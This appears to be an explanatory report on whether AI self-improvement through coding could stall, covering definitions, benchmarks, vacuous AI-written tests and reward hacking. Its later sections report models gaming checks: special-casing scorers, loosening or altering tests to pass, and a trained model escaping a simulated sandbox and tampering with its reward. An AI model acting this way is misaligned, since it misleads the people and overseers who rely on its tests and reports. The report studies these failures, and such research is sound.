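# Could AI self-improvement through coding stall? The evidence from coding assistants and their failures

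## What would it mean for AI self-improvement through coding to stall?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building their successors. In 2026, its most concrete form is AI models writing code, which is much of the work of building AI models. Models that program better should therefore bring the next generation sooner, and that generation should program better still. Few people dispute that AI contributes to this work, since it now writes most of the code at the leading companies. They disagree about whether that contribution leads to models that contribute even more, and about how long the cycle can continue.

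A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers, called weights, rather than in code that somebody wrote line by line. An automatic training process adjusts the weights using huge amounts of text and practice tasks. Programmers write the software that prepares the data, spreads the training over thousands of chips, tries out new ideas on small models and scores the results. Coding is therefore a large part of AI research, but not all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the maker of ChatGPT uses its own models, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's researchers handed more work of every kind to AI between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the work they handed over.

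### From Good to the laboratories

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers, guessed in a 1951 review of Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* that a machine would probably pass from our intellectual inferior to our superior if it "could do its own programming". The famous version of his argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), concerns design in general. If a machine far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

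The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a slightly better machine sets off an explosion only if each gain in intelligence produces a comparable gain in the next design. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise explicitly in 2010 and called it the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this term and many others.

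Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", recast the premise as a question about returns on investment. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. In Enrico Fermi's pile of 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down. For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky described a "fizzle", in which k is below one because each further gain takes exponentially more effort; a "combustion", in which k is slightly above one and progress resembles ordinary economic growth; and an "explosion", in which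 k is far above one.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the middle case very unlikely. In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a self-improving process "should either flatline or blow up", since anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A reader named Goetz objected that this convinces only someone who assumes the process has no negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for an example, and why the AI would not simply get rid of it. Later writers have suggested scarce chips, slow experiments, and the hours people need to review what machines produce. In *Hard Takeoff*, from the same month, Yudkowsky also argued that an AI would need not only to rewrite its own source code but also to understand the theory of AI the way human researchers do.

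Early writers pictured a "seed AI", a program built to inspect and rewrite itself. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, lists neural networks among the designs for which this would be harder. Self-improvement is nevertheless now under way with neural networks, mostly because today's models do the jobs of the people who train their successors, rather than rewriting their own weights.

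AI companies took up the old term "recursive self-improvement" in 2026. In February OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), presented it as having helped to engineer itself. In June Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. The phrase then "erupted on social media", according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), which also noted a strong flavour of marketing. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the same day its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the pace of progress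 could last into recursive self-improvement.

### Competing definitions

These statements are not all about the same thing. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people use the term for feedback of very different strengths. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk according to METR, use it whenever the abilities of models help to improve models at all. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 uses a similarly broad definition, "AI development is itself accelerated by AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

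Others require feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, takes this view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says the loop must be closed, each round must yield bigger improvements than the last, and friction must not cancel out the gains. Anthropic's report sets the threshold at full autonomy, meaning a system that can design and develop its own successor without anyone's help. Cunningham's survey shows that Jack Clark, one of the report's two writers, used two senses in the same month: a "maximalist" version, which is the autonomous one, and a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

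Much of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore about how to define the term. Under the loosest definition, it began decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design computers, but it has not begun under Anthropic's definition.

Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that even complete automation of AI research need not produce Good's explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may limit progress. Conversely, progress could keep accelerating while a fixed number of people stayed in the loop.

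From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly, to mean that AI contributes to making better AI, which then contributes more. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more demanding idea that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. That happens only when improvements feed back more than proportionally into further improvement.

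### Agents, tests and measures

From 2021 to 2024, most programmers who used AI had a coding assistant. The model suggested a line or a function, and a person accepted it, ran it and checked whether it worked. A coding agent edits the files itself, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, over many steps, without a person involved in each one. The same model can serve as an assistant or an agent. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, tests and a memory of what it has already tried. Anthropic dates the first climb in its engineers' output to 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it.

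An agent needs a way to check whether its change worked. The most common is the unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result. For a function that computes averages, a unit test might supply 2, 4 and 9 and check that the answer is 5. A benchmark applies the same principle to grading models, using a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. For example, SWE-bench gives the model a real open-source project and a real bug report, and counts the task as solved if the model's fix passes the project's own tests. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them.

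Developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be verified automatically. Code suits this method unusually well because a computer can run a thousand attempts against the tests without a person reading any of them. There is no such test for whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

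Two measures recur in arguments about the pace of all this. One is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines through the length of tasks in human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, then set models to the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the rest of the procedure: about eight runs per model on each task, and a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

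p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour job. The figure is also rough. METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for the newest models, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating it.

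The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still track progress after any single benchmark saturates. It covers general capability, whereas the time horizon is based mostly on software tasks. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the ECI in their calculations, warn that both measures have flaws.

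### Three ways to stall

If self-improvement through coding stalled, AI could still improve through more computing power, even if AI's own coding contributed nothing. "Stall" can mean three different outcomes, and each would need different evidence to establish.

Coding ability itself might level off. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the exponential curves of recent years turn out to be S-curves, and more data and computing power don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. Evidence of levelling off would be time horizons and coding scores that stay flat over several generations of models from several companies. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, because scores also stay flat when models reach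 the limit of a test. METR described Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as already near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Alternatively, coding might keep improving without making AI research faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If coding takes up 40% of the time between an idea and a finished model, and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its coding figures.

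The evidence for this kind of stall would be coding scores that climb while general capability, on a scale such as the ECI, rises no faster each year than before. But if good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady pace could hide a real contribution from AI. Rapid growth in computing power can cause the opposite error, because it can speed up progress that is then wrongly credited to coding.

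The last possibility is that research speeds up and the speed-up then fades. METR lists reasons why it might fade, including shortages of data and of computing power for training and experiments, but it finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If the speed-up did fade, the pace of research would rise above its old trend and later fall back, even while staff and computing power grew at least as fast as before. If those inputs slowed at the same time, it would be hard to tell what caused the fall. Early on, a temporary speed-up also looks just like the start of a lasting one, or as Lambert puts it, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-curve).

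### What past failures imply

A few years ago, coding assistants wrote unit tests that passed whether or not the code was right, and they produced code that experienced engineers would not accept. Later models do much better on many such problems. People draw opposite conclusions from this history.

On one reading, the failures pointed to a lasting limit that better scores have hidden. On this view, models become good at whatever their training can score but lack the judgement to see whether the score measures what matters. Salvaggio argues that strength on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. Lambert, drawing on experience of training models, also argues that agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that running more agents in parallel mostly produces more repetition.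 Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, add experimental evidence that loops in which a model criticises and revises its own work tend to level off after a few rounds, and that the systems that keep improving still depend on outside benchmarks and criteria designed by people. They conclude that current models are below a threshold for sustained self-improvement. However, several of the experiments behind that conclusion date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

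Anthropic's report draws the opposite lesson. It suggests that research taste may be one more thing that AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at", as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Many wrong predictions about what models would never do support this argument. But the failures that have disappeared were ones that people had noticed, could describe and could mostly score, which made them easier to train away. Pachocki, who is no sceptic, writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. This difference in speed doesn't imply a permanent limit, but it does make the past rate of repair a poor guide to how soon research taste will improve.

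How each failure went away matters more than how many did. If vacuous tests and unacceptable code became rarer as models grew more capable in general, without anyone targeting those faults, Anthropic's inference is much stronger. If they became rarer only where somebody had built a check for them, the remaining limits will be overcome no faster than people or models can devise checks for good research.

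## Why did coding assistants write tests that check nothing, and do they still?

Vacuous tests, which pass whether or not the code is correct, are a problem for self-improvement because they let an agent move on with a broken program. Tests written by the models of 2026 are far more likely to run than those written by early coding assistants. But many are still too loose to catch the faults they should, and letting agents run and repair their own tests has done little to change that.

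### How a test can run every line and check nothing

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of 100 or more. In the programming language Python, the function could look like this:

```
def final_price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The crudest vacuous test asserts something that always holds, such as that true equals true. It may call the function first, but it doesn't check the result. A less obvious one calls the function with an order of 120 and checks only that it returns something. Both tests would pass even if the function took 90% off instead of 10%.

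Other vacuous tests look strict because they expect an exact number, but that number comes from running the code being tested. If the programmer had typed 0.8 by mistake, a model could run the function on 120, get 96, and write a test that expects 96. That test would pass until somebody corrected the mistake.

Tests can also go wrong through mocks. A mock stands in for a part of a program that is inconvenient to use in a test. For example, programmers mock a payment service so that the tests don't charge a real card every time they run. But if the mock replaces the code being tested, the test checks nothing. If a test swaps final_price for a mock that returns 108 and then checks that the answer is 108, it passes without running any of the shop's own code.

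Suppose the shop's function has two tests, one with an order of 120 and one with an order of 50, and each checks only that the result is not empty. Together they run every line, since 120 takes the discounted branch and 50 takes the other. To find out how much they check, we can make four copies of the function, plant one small fault in each, and run the tests on every copy.

| Planted fault | "Not empty" checks at 120 and 50 | Exact checks at 120 and 50 | Exact checks at 120, 100 and 50 |
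|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 becomes 0.8 | missed | caught | caught |
| "at least 100" becomes "over 100" | missed | missed | caught |
| 100 becomes 101 | missed | missed | caught |
| undiscounted branch returns 0 | missed | caught | caught |
| **Line coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The "not empty" tests pass on all four faulty copies. Even the copy that charges 0 for small orders passes, because zero is a number and therefore not empty. Exact checks at the same two inputs, expecting 108 for an order of 120 and 50 for an order of 50, catch two of the faults. The other two faults don't change the result at either input, so catching them takes a third test, which expects 90 for an order of exactly 100.

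The last two rows of the table hold the usual measures of a set of tests. Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues (2026), in *TAM-Eval*, define them in the standard way:

line coverage = lines that the tests execute / all executable lines × 100

mutation score = planted faults that make a test fail / all planted faults × 100

Low coverage is informative, since a test can't check code that it never runs. High coverage is much less informative, as the first column of the table shows. The mutation score is closer to what a programmer wants to know, but it takes more computation because the tests have to run again for every planted fault. Some planted changes also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so no test could catch them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20% of planted changes are of this kind. The score also depends on which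 faults somebody thought to plant. For example, the three exact tests would miss a bug that doubled the price of every order above 10,000.

### Why the early models wrote them

Schäfer, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, describe in unusual detail what an early model did when asked for unit tests. They built a tool called TestPilot around OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and ran it on 25 JavaScript packages that offered 1,684 functions in total. For each function, TestPilot first gave the model little more than the name and parameters, then tried longer prompts that added the function's code, documentation and usage examples. The model could not run code itself. TestPilot ran each test, and if the test failed, it showed the model the error message and asked once for a corrected version.

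In the median package, 48% of the general-purpose language model's tests passed. The passing tests executed a median of 70.2% of the statements in a package, a measure very close to line coverage. Nessie, a conventional tool built to generate tests by calling functions with random inputs, reached 51.3%.

Schäfer and colleagues also counted the tests with a non-trivial assertion, meaning one that depends on at least one function from the package under test. In the median package, only 61.4% of the tests had one. This count is generous, because a test that only checks for a non-empty result would qualify. For a package that downloads images, every test called the package's functions but none contained an assertion. For another, which compresses folders, the passing tests reached 84% statement coverage without a single non-trivial assertion. Such tests still fail if the code crashes, but they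 would accept any result it returned.

The tests also repeated each other a lot. In the median package, only about a tenth of the passing tests ran a statement that no other test ran.

One reason is that language models learn to produce text that resembles their training data. Schäfer and colleagues expected the model to write assertions simply because most tests in that data have them. They did not expect it to test unusual inputs, which are rare in the data. A model can easily learn from examples that a test imports the package, calls the function and asserts something, but the examples don't contain the correct answer for a function the model has never seen.

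The model could not run the code, so it also had to guess what the code would return. In a package for geographical coordinates, it wrote a test that expected a distance of about 131 when the correct value was about 130,584. In another package, it expected the name "United States" when the code returned "United States of America". Wrong expected values accounted for a median of 19.2% of the failures. A loose check cannot fail this way, so keeping only the tests that pass tends to favor loose ones. This effect was modest in TestPilot, where the pass rate in the median package was 48.0% for all tests and 43.7% for tests with a non-trivial assertion.

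The third reason still applies to models released since 2023. The model usually had the code, or part of it, but no separate statement of what the code was supposed to do, so it inferred the intended behaviour from the actual behaviour. TestPilot's second attempt encouraged this. One of the functions joined two lists of changes to a document. The model's test expected six items in the result, but the function returned five, so the test failed with an error message that five was not equal to six. The model then changed the test to expect five. Five was right, because the function merges neighbouring items that have the same formatting. But if a bug had made the function lose an item, the error message would have been identical, and the model would most likely have made the same change.

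Older test generators copied the code's behaviour on purpose. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) explains that those tools wrote regression tests, which record what a program does now so that programmers notice if a later change alters it. This is a good use of a copied value if the program is already correct, but the copied value is no evidence that it is.

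Other early work supports this. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of the field that models such as Codex and GPT-3.5 wrote tests in a human-like style but struggled to cover complex code, and often produced "test smells", meaning redundant or trivial tests. Meta filtered the output of its own tool, TestGen-LLM. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), the filter accepted a test only if it built, passed reliably and increased coverage, and most candidates failed at least one of these conditions. The filter was sensible, but both of the "not empty" tests above would have met all three conditions if the shop's function had no existing tests.

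### Agents fixed the tests that would not run

Coding agents can run their own tests, so they don't need to guess what the code returns. They also write tests readily. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 public projects. They identified a coding agent, such as Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor, as author or co-author of 48,563 commits. Of these, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits.

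The agents also added mocks more often, in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests. In 2023 the problem had been too few mocks. Schäfer and colleagues noted that the model used none for a package that connects to an outside service, though proper tests would have needed them. Hora and Robbes quote the programmer Kent Beck complaining that a model will use a mock, seemingly at random, when the real object would do.

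These figures don't establish that the agents used too many mocks. Hora and Robbes counted mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in names in the code. This method can't distinguish a sensible stand-in for a payment service from a mock that leaves the test checking nothing. Agents may also get more work on the kinds of program that need mocks, although the gap remained, at 36% to 28%, in the projects where agents were most active. Any person who pastes in a model's code without crediting it also ends up in the comparison group, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on how assistants behave.

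*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) presents MockBench, a benchmark for the quality of mocks. It has 165 tasks from real Java and Python projects, each with a reference set of tests that people had written or extended. Ning, Dong and colleagues removed the mocks from each set, along with the mocks' responses to the program's calls and the checks on how the program used the mocks. The model had to put these back. The ordinary checks on the program's final result stayed in place, so a whole test can hardly be vacuous. MockBench measures how much less strict the tests become in the parts the model writes.

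Ning and colleagues tested six models, which answered in a single attempt, and three agents, which could run the tests and repair them for up to five minutes. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the fair comparison is with that model working alone.

| | DeepSeek alone | Three agents using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that pass | 44% | 71–89% |
| Python tests that pass | 87% | 79–96% |
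| Planted faults caught, Java | 69% | 60–71% |
| Planted faults caught, Python | 98% | 70–90% |

In Java, where small errors in names and types stop a program from compiling, running the tests made a large difference. Nearly all the agents' remaining failures came from running out of time. But the tests were no better at catching faults. The planted faults here were mistakes in how the program used its dependencies, such as making a call twice, leaving it out or making two calls in the wrong order. The reference tests caught all of them.

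The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because Ning and colleagues scored fault detection only on tests that passed. In Java, the agents got many more tests to pass than DeepSeek did alone, presumably including harder ones that DeepSeek alone never finished. This explains less of the gap in Python, where two of the three agents completed about as many sets of tests as DeepSeek did alone and still caught fewer faults.

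A task from a project called Zipkin shows how an agent can make a test too loose. The reference test required the program to request a database version exactly twice. Claude Code wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed, as it would have if the program had made the call fifty times. Loosening the check removed the error message, which is enough to explain the change without assuming that the agent was trying to cheat, a separate problem. In the failures that Ning and colleagues reviewed by hand, errors in this kind of check appeared in 67% of the agents' Java cases and 82% of their Python cases. Most often, the agent had left a check out altogether.

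With one minute per task, the agents got 10.5% of the Java tests and 5.5% of the Python tests to pass. With ten minutes, more than 90% passed in both languages. But the agents' mocks agreed no more closely with the reference at ten minutes than at five, and on most measures they agreed slightly less.

The repair loop has eliminated tests that don't compile, because they produce error messages and agents have become very good at acting on those. It has not fixed tests that are too loose, because they pass and give the agent no error to act on. This is much what one would expect if models improve mainly where something checks their work.

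But better models also write better tests without a repair loop. Tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote alone caught 91% of the planted faults in Java and 96% in Python, while those from the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B caught 67% and 80%. Either general ability carries over to this task or OpenAI trained for something close to it, and the benchmark doesn't show which. Ning and colleagues didn't test an agent that used GPT-5.5, so the loosening they found may be partly a weakness of DeepSeek. They also counted some debatable departures as errors. In one case, a model used a real settings object instead of a mock, which many programmers would prefer.

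TAM-Eval, by Bruches and colleagues, covers a broader range of work. In its 1,539 tasks, drawn from Python, Java and Go projects, a model had to write a test file, repair a broken one or update an outdated one. In almost a third of the repair tasks, the model had to restore missing assertions or other checks. Models saw the results of running their tests and had up to three attempts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a pass rate of 42% and raised line coverage by an average of 20.8 percentage points and the mutation score by 11.7. The next best, GPT-OSS-120B, raised them by 16.3 and 8.5, and the other four models did far worse.

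For every model, coverage rose by about twice as much as the mutation score. Some of that gap is natural, since running a line is easier than checking it, and even good tests miss some planted faults. But loose tests would also produce this gap. All of these models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

Only the failures that a computer detects automatically have clearly become less common: tests that do not compile, call functions that do not exist or never signal that they have finished. Missing checks, loose checks and answers copied from the code have persisted. It is harder to say whether tests with no assertions at all have become rare, because neither MockBench nor TAM-Eval repeats the count that Schäfer and colleagues made in 2023.

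### Whether the scores track real bugs

Planted faults are artificial, so tests that score well at catching them may not catch the bugs that programmers really make. Two well-known earlier studies had raised this doubt about tests written by people. Larger sets of tests tend to have higher coverage and higher mutation scores, and they also tend to catch more bugs. When researchers compared sets of the same size, much of the relationship between these measures and the number of bugs caught disappeared.

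Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with tests written by AI. They had 11 models, some in two modes, write tests for the buggy and fixed versions of 318 pieces of Java code that had contained real bugs. This produced 8,268 sets of tests, with just over 100,000 individual tests in total.

Whether coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing models depended on which version of the code the model saw. In the regression setting, the model sees the correct code and writes tests to guard against later mistakes. When models saw the fixed code and their tests had to catch the bug, mutation scores and some kinds of coverage were useful, even among test sets of the same size. When models saw the buggy code and their tests had to expose the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable guide. The mutation score could not be used at all, because it requires tests that pass on the original code,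 and a test that exposes the bug fails on that code.

For example, suppose the shop's code already contains the mistaken 0.8, and a model writes three exact tests from it, expecting 96, 80 and 50. The tests run every line, so their coverage is perfect. If someone then plants faults like the four above in this version, the tests catch them all, so their mutation score is perfect too. But the test suite would fail if someone corrected the 0.8.

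An agent writing new software is usually testing code that it has just written and that may well be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied tests for code that is assumed to be correct. Of the earlier evaluations that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only one gave models code that might contain bugs. MockBench and TAM-Eval also start from code assumed to be correct. Their scores are therefore a fair guide to how well AI-written tests protect working software, but a poor guide to how well an agent can catch its own errors.

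Models can sometimes catch bugs in the code they read. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which models wrote tests that exposed a bug in the code they were reading, though less often than when they read the correct version. In other work they cite, documentation helped models infer what the code was meant to do. In the shop example, a model that had also read the sign in the window would easily catch the 0.8.

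### Putting the missed faults to work

A planted fault that no test catches shows exactly what the tests lack. In the shop example, one can show a model the copy with "over 100" and ask for a test that passes on the original and fails on the copy. The model then has to find the only input on which the two differ, which is 100. This replaces a vague instruction to test more thoroughly with a task that can be checked automatically, and "not empty" assertions can't pass the check.

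According to Chang and colleagues, a system called MuTAP was the first to give missed faults back to a language model in this way. It raised both the mutation score and the share of real bugs found, but its developers tried it only on short exercises and student programs. Chang and colleagues applied the idea to larger projects in AdverTest, which sets two agents against each other. One agent writes tests, and the other plants single-line faults that it expects the current tests to miss. AdverTest runs the tests on every faulty copy that compiles, and a fault survives if it causes no new failures compared with the original program. The first agent then writes tests to catch the surviving faults, and the second looks for new gaps.

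On a standard collection of real Java bugs, AdverTest's fault detection rate was 8.56% higher than that of the best earlier method based on language models, and 50.20% higher than that of EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests automatically. It also detected 11 of 12 bugs in a small Python trial. The gain over other AI methods is modest for a system that needs repeated rounds of planting bugs, running tests and rewriting them.

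Current models are good at planting bugs, which is half of this work. Kiele and colleagues gave five models short programming problems, each with a correct solution and basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that the tests would miss. The models had one attempt per problem and could not run any code. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether each bug was genuine. The models produced a genuine bug that the basic tests missed in 87.7% of attempts on one collection of problems and 79.1% on another. When the models did not see the tests, the figures were 12.2% and 23.0%. For a conventional tool that changes code by fixed rules, they were 4.4% and 5.7%.

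These were short functions with only a handful of basic tests each, so there were plenty of gaps to find. Even so, the result suggests that a model that writes loose tests can often work out what they would miss when someone asks it to. When it writes tests in the usual way, it stops once they pass. That weakness should be easier to train or engineer away than an inability to see the problem, and the faults that survive the tests provide the score that such training would need.

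AdverTest has the same limit as the mutation score it relies on. During its loop, it treats the program as correct and uses any known buggy version only for grading afterwards. Planting more faults makes the tests check the program's existing behavior more strictly, but it can't reveal that this behavior is wrong. To detect that, the tests need to be based on something other than the code.

Sion and April propose to get it from the written specification. In their scheme, a separate verifier certifies the program instead of the agent that built it. The verifier first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, then reads the code and adds tests for planted faults that the first tests missed. They tried this on three small services with 46 planted faults. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation or tests caught significantly more of the faults than the builder's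 own tests did. It also revealed ambiguities in the specification, though in rare cases its tests required behaviour that the specification did not. Using a model from a different company as the verifier brought no further improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from starting without the builder's context. The builder's programs were all correct, however, so the experiment shows that a second agent writes tests that guard better against later mistakes, but not how often it would catch a builder that had misunderstood the specification.

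## Why do capable models sometimes cheat the tests?

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing the task. Unlike writing a loose test, which is usually an oversight, reward hacking often happens when the model can tell that nobody wanted the shortcut and could have done the task or reported that it was impossible. More capable models won't necessarily cheat less, since finding a loophole also takes ability.

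*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test in which METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program seemed almost infinitely fast because it skipped the computation and returned an answer that the scoring software had already worked out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan respected the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably maintained that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

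Most cheats fall into a few broad kinds. A model can special-case a test by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. It can also alter the test or the scoring program, or evade the check so that it no longer compares anything.

### How training rewards a cheat

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the shop's discount function, and rewards every attempt that gives the right price for orders of 120, 100 and 50. Most of the rewarded attempts calculate the discount. But an attempt that only lists the three expected prices gets the same reward, so training also makes the model more likely to list expected answers.

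How much cheating the training reinforces depends on how often honest work succeeds. If a share p of all attempts pass honestly and a share q pass by cheating, then

cheats as a share of rewarded attempts = q / (p + q)

On an easy task, where p is 80% and q is 1%, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. On a hard task, where p is also 1%, half are. If the test is wrong and no correct program can pass it, p is zero and every rewarded attempt is a cheat, however rare cheating was at the start. Real training is more complicated, but this is why a few broken tasks can do a lot of harm. Models can also carry the habit to tasks other than the one where they learned it. METR's tests give models no reward, so METR takes cheating on them as evidence of something the models learned in training.

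Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as cheatable, broken or misconfigured.

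Anthropic also tested how training on such environments affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found could be cheated. It then placed the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly.

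The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the 80 environments caused the harm. But flawed environments were more concentrated here than in an ordinary training run, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much harm they usually do.

### How often models cheat

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated in every run. The rate may be higher because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea, but the tasks may also be harder. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. METR had also paid people to score well on its tasks, and it knew of only one case where any of them had done something similar.

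METR had to read suspicious runs by hand, and it probably missed some cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written task, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They did this for 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 difficult contest problems. In one version they altered a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

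OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty was not the main reason for the cheating.

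These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. They also depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strict one. For o3, the strict instruction cut the rate from over 85% to 33%. One of the loose instructions asked only for code that followed the written task and left the tests alone, so the models weren't just obeying an order to pass the tests.

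### Are the rates falling?

They probably are at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Several of these cards give results on the company's own set of impossible coding tasks. The figures below come from the technology site AllThings.How and from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card.

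| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the default rate stayed the same, but the rate with an instruction fell by two thirds. This is useful progress because a company can include such an instruction in every job it gives an agent.

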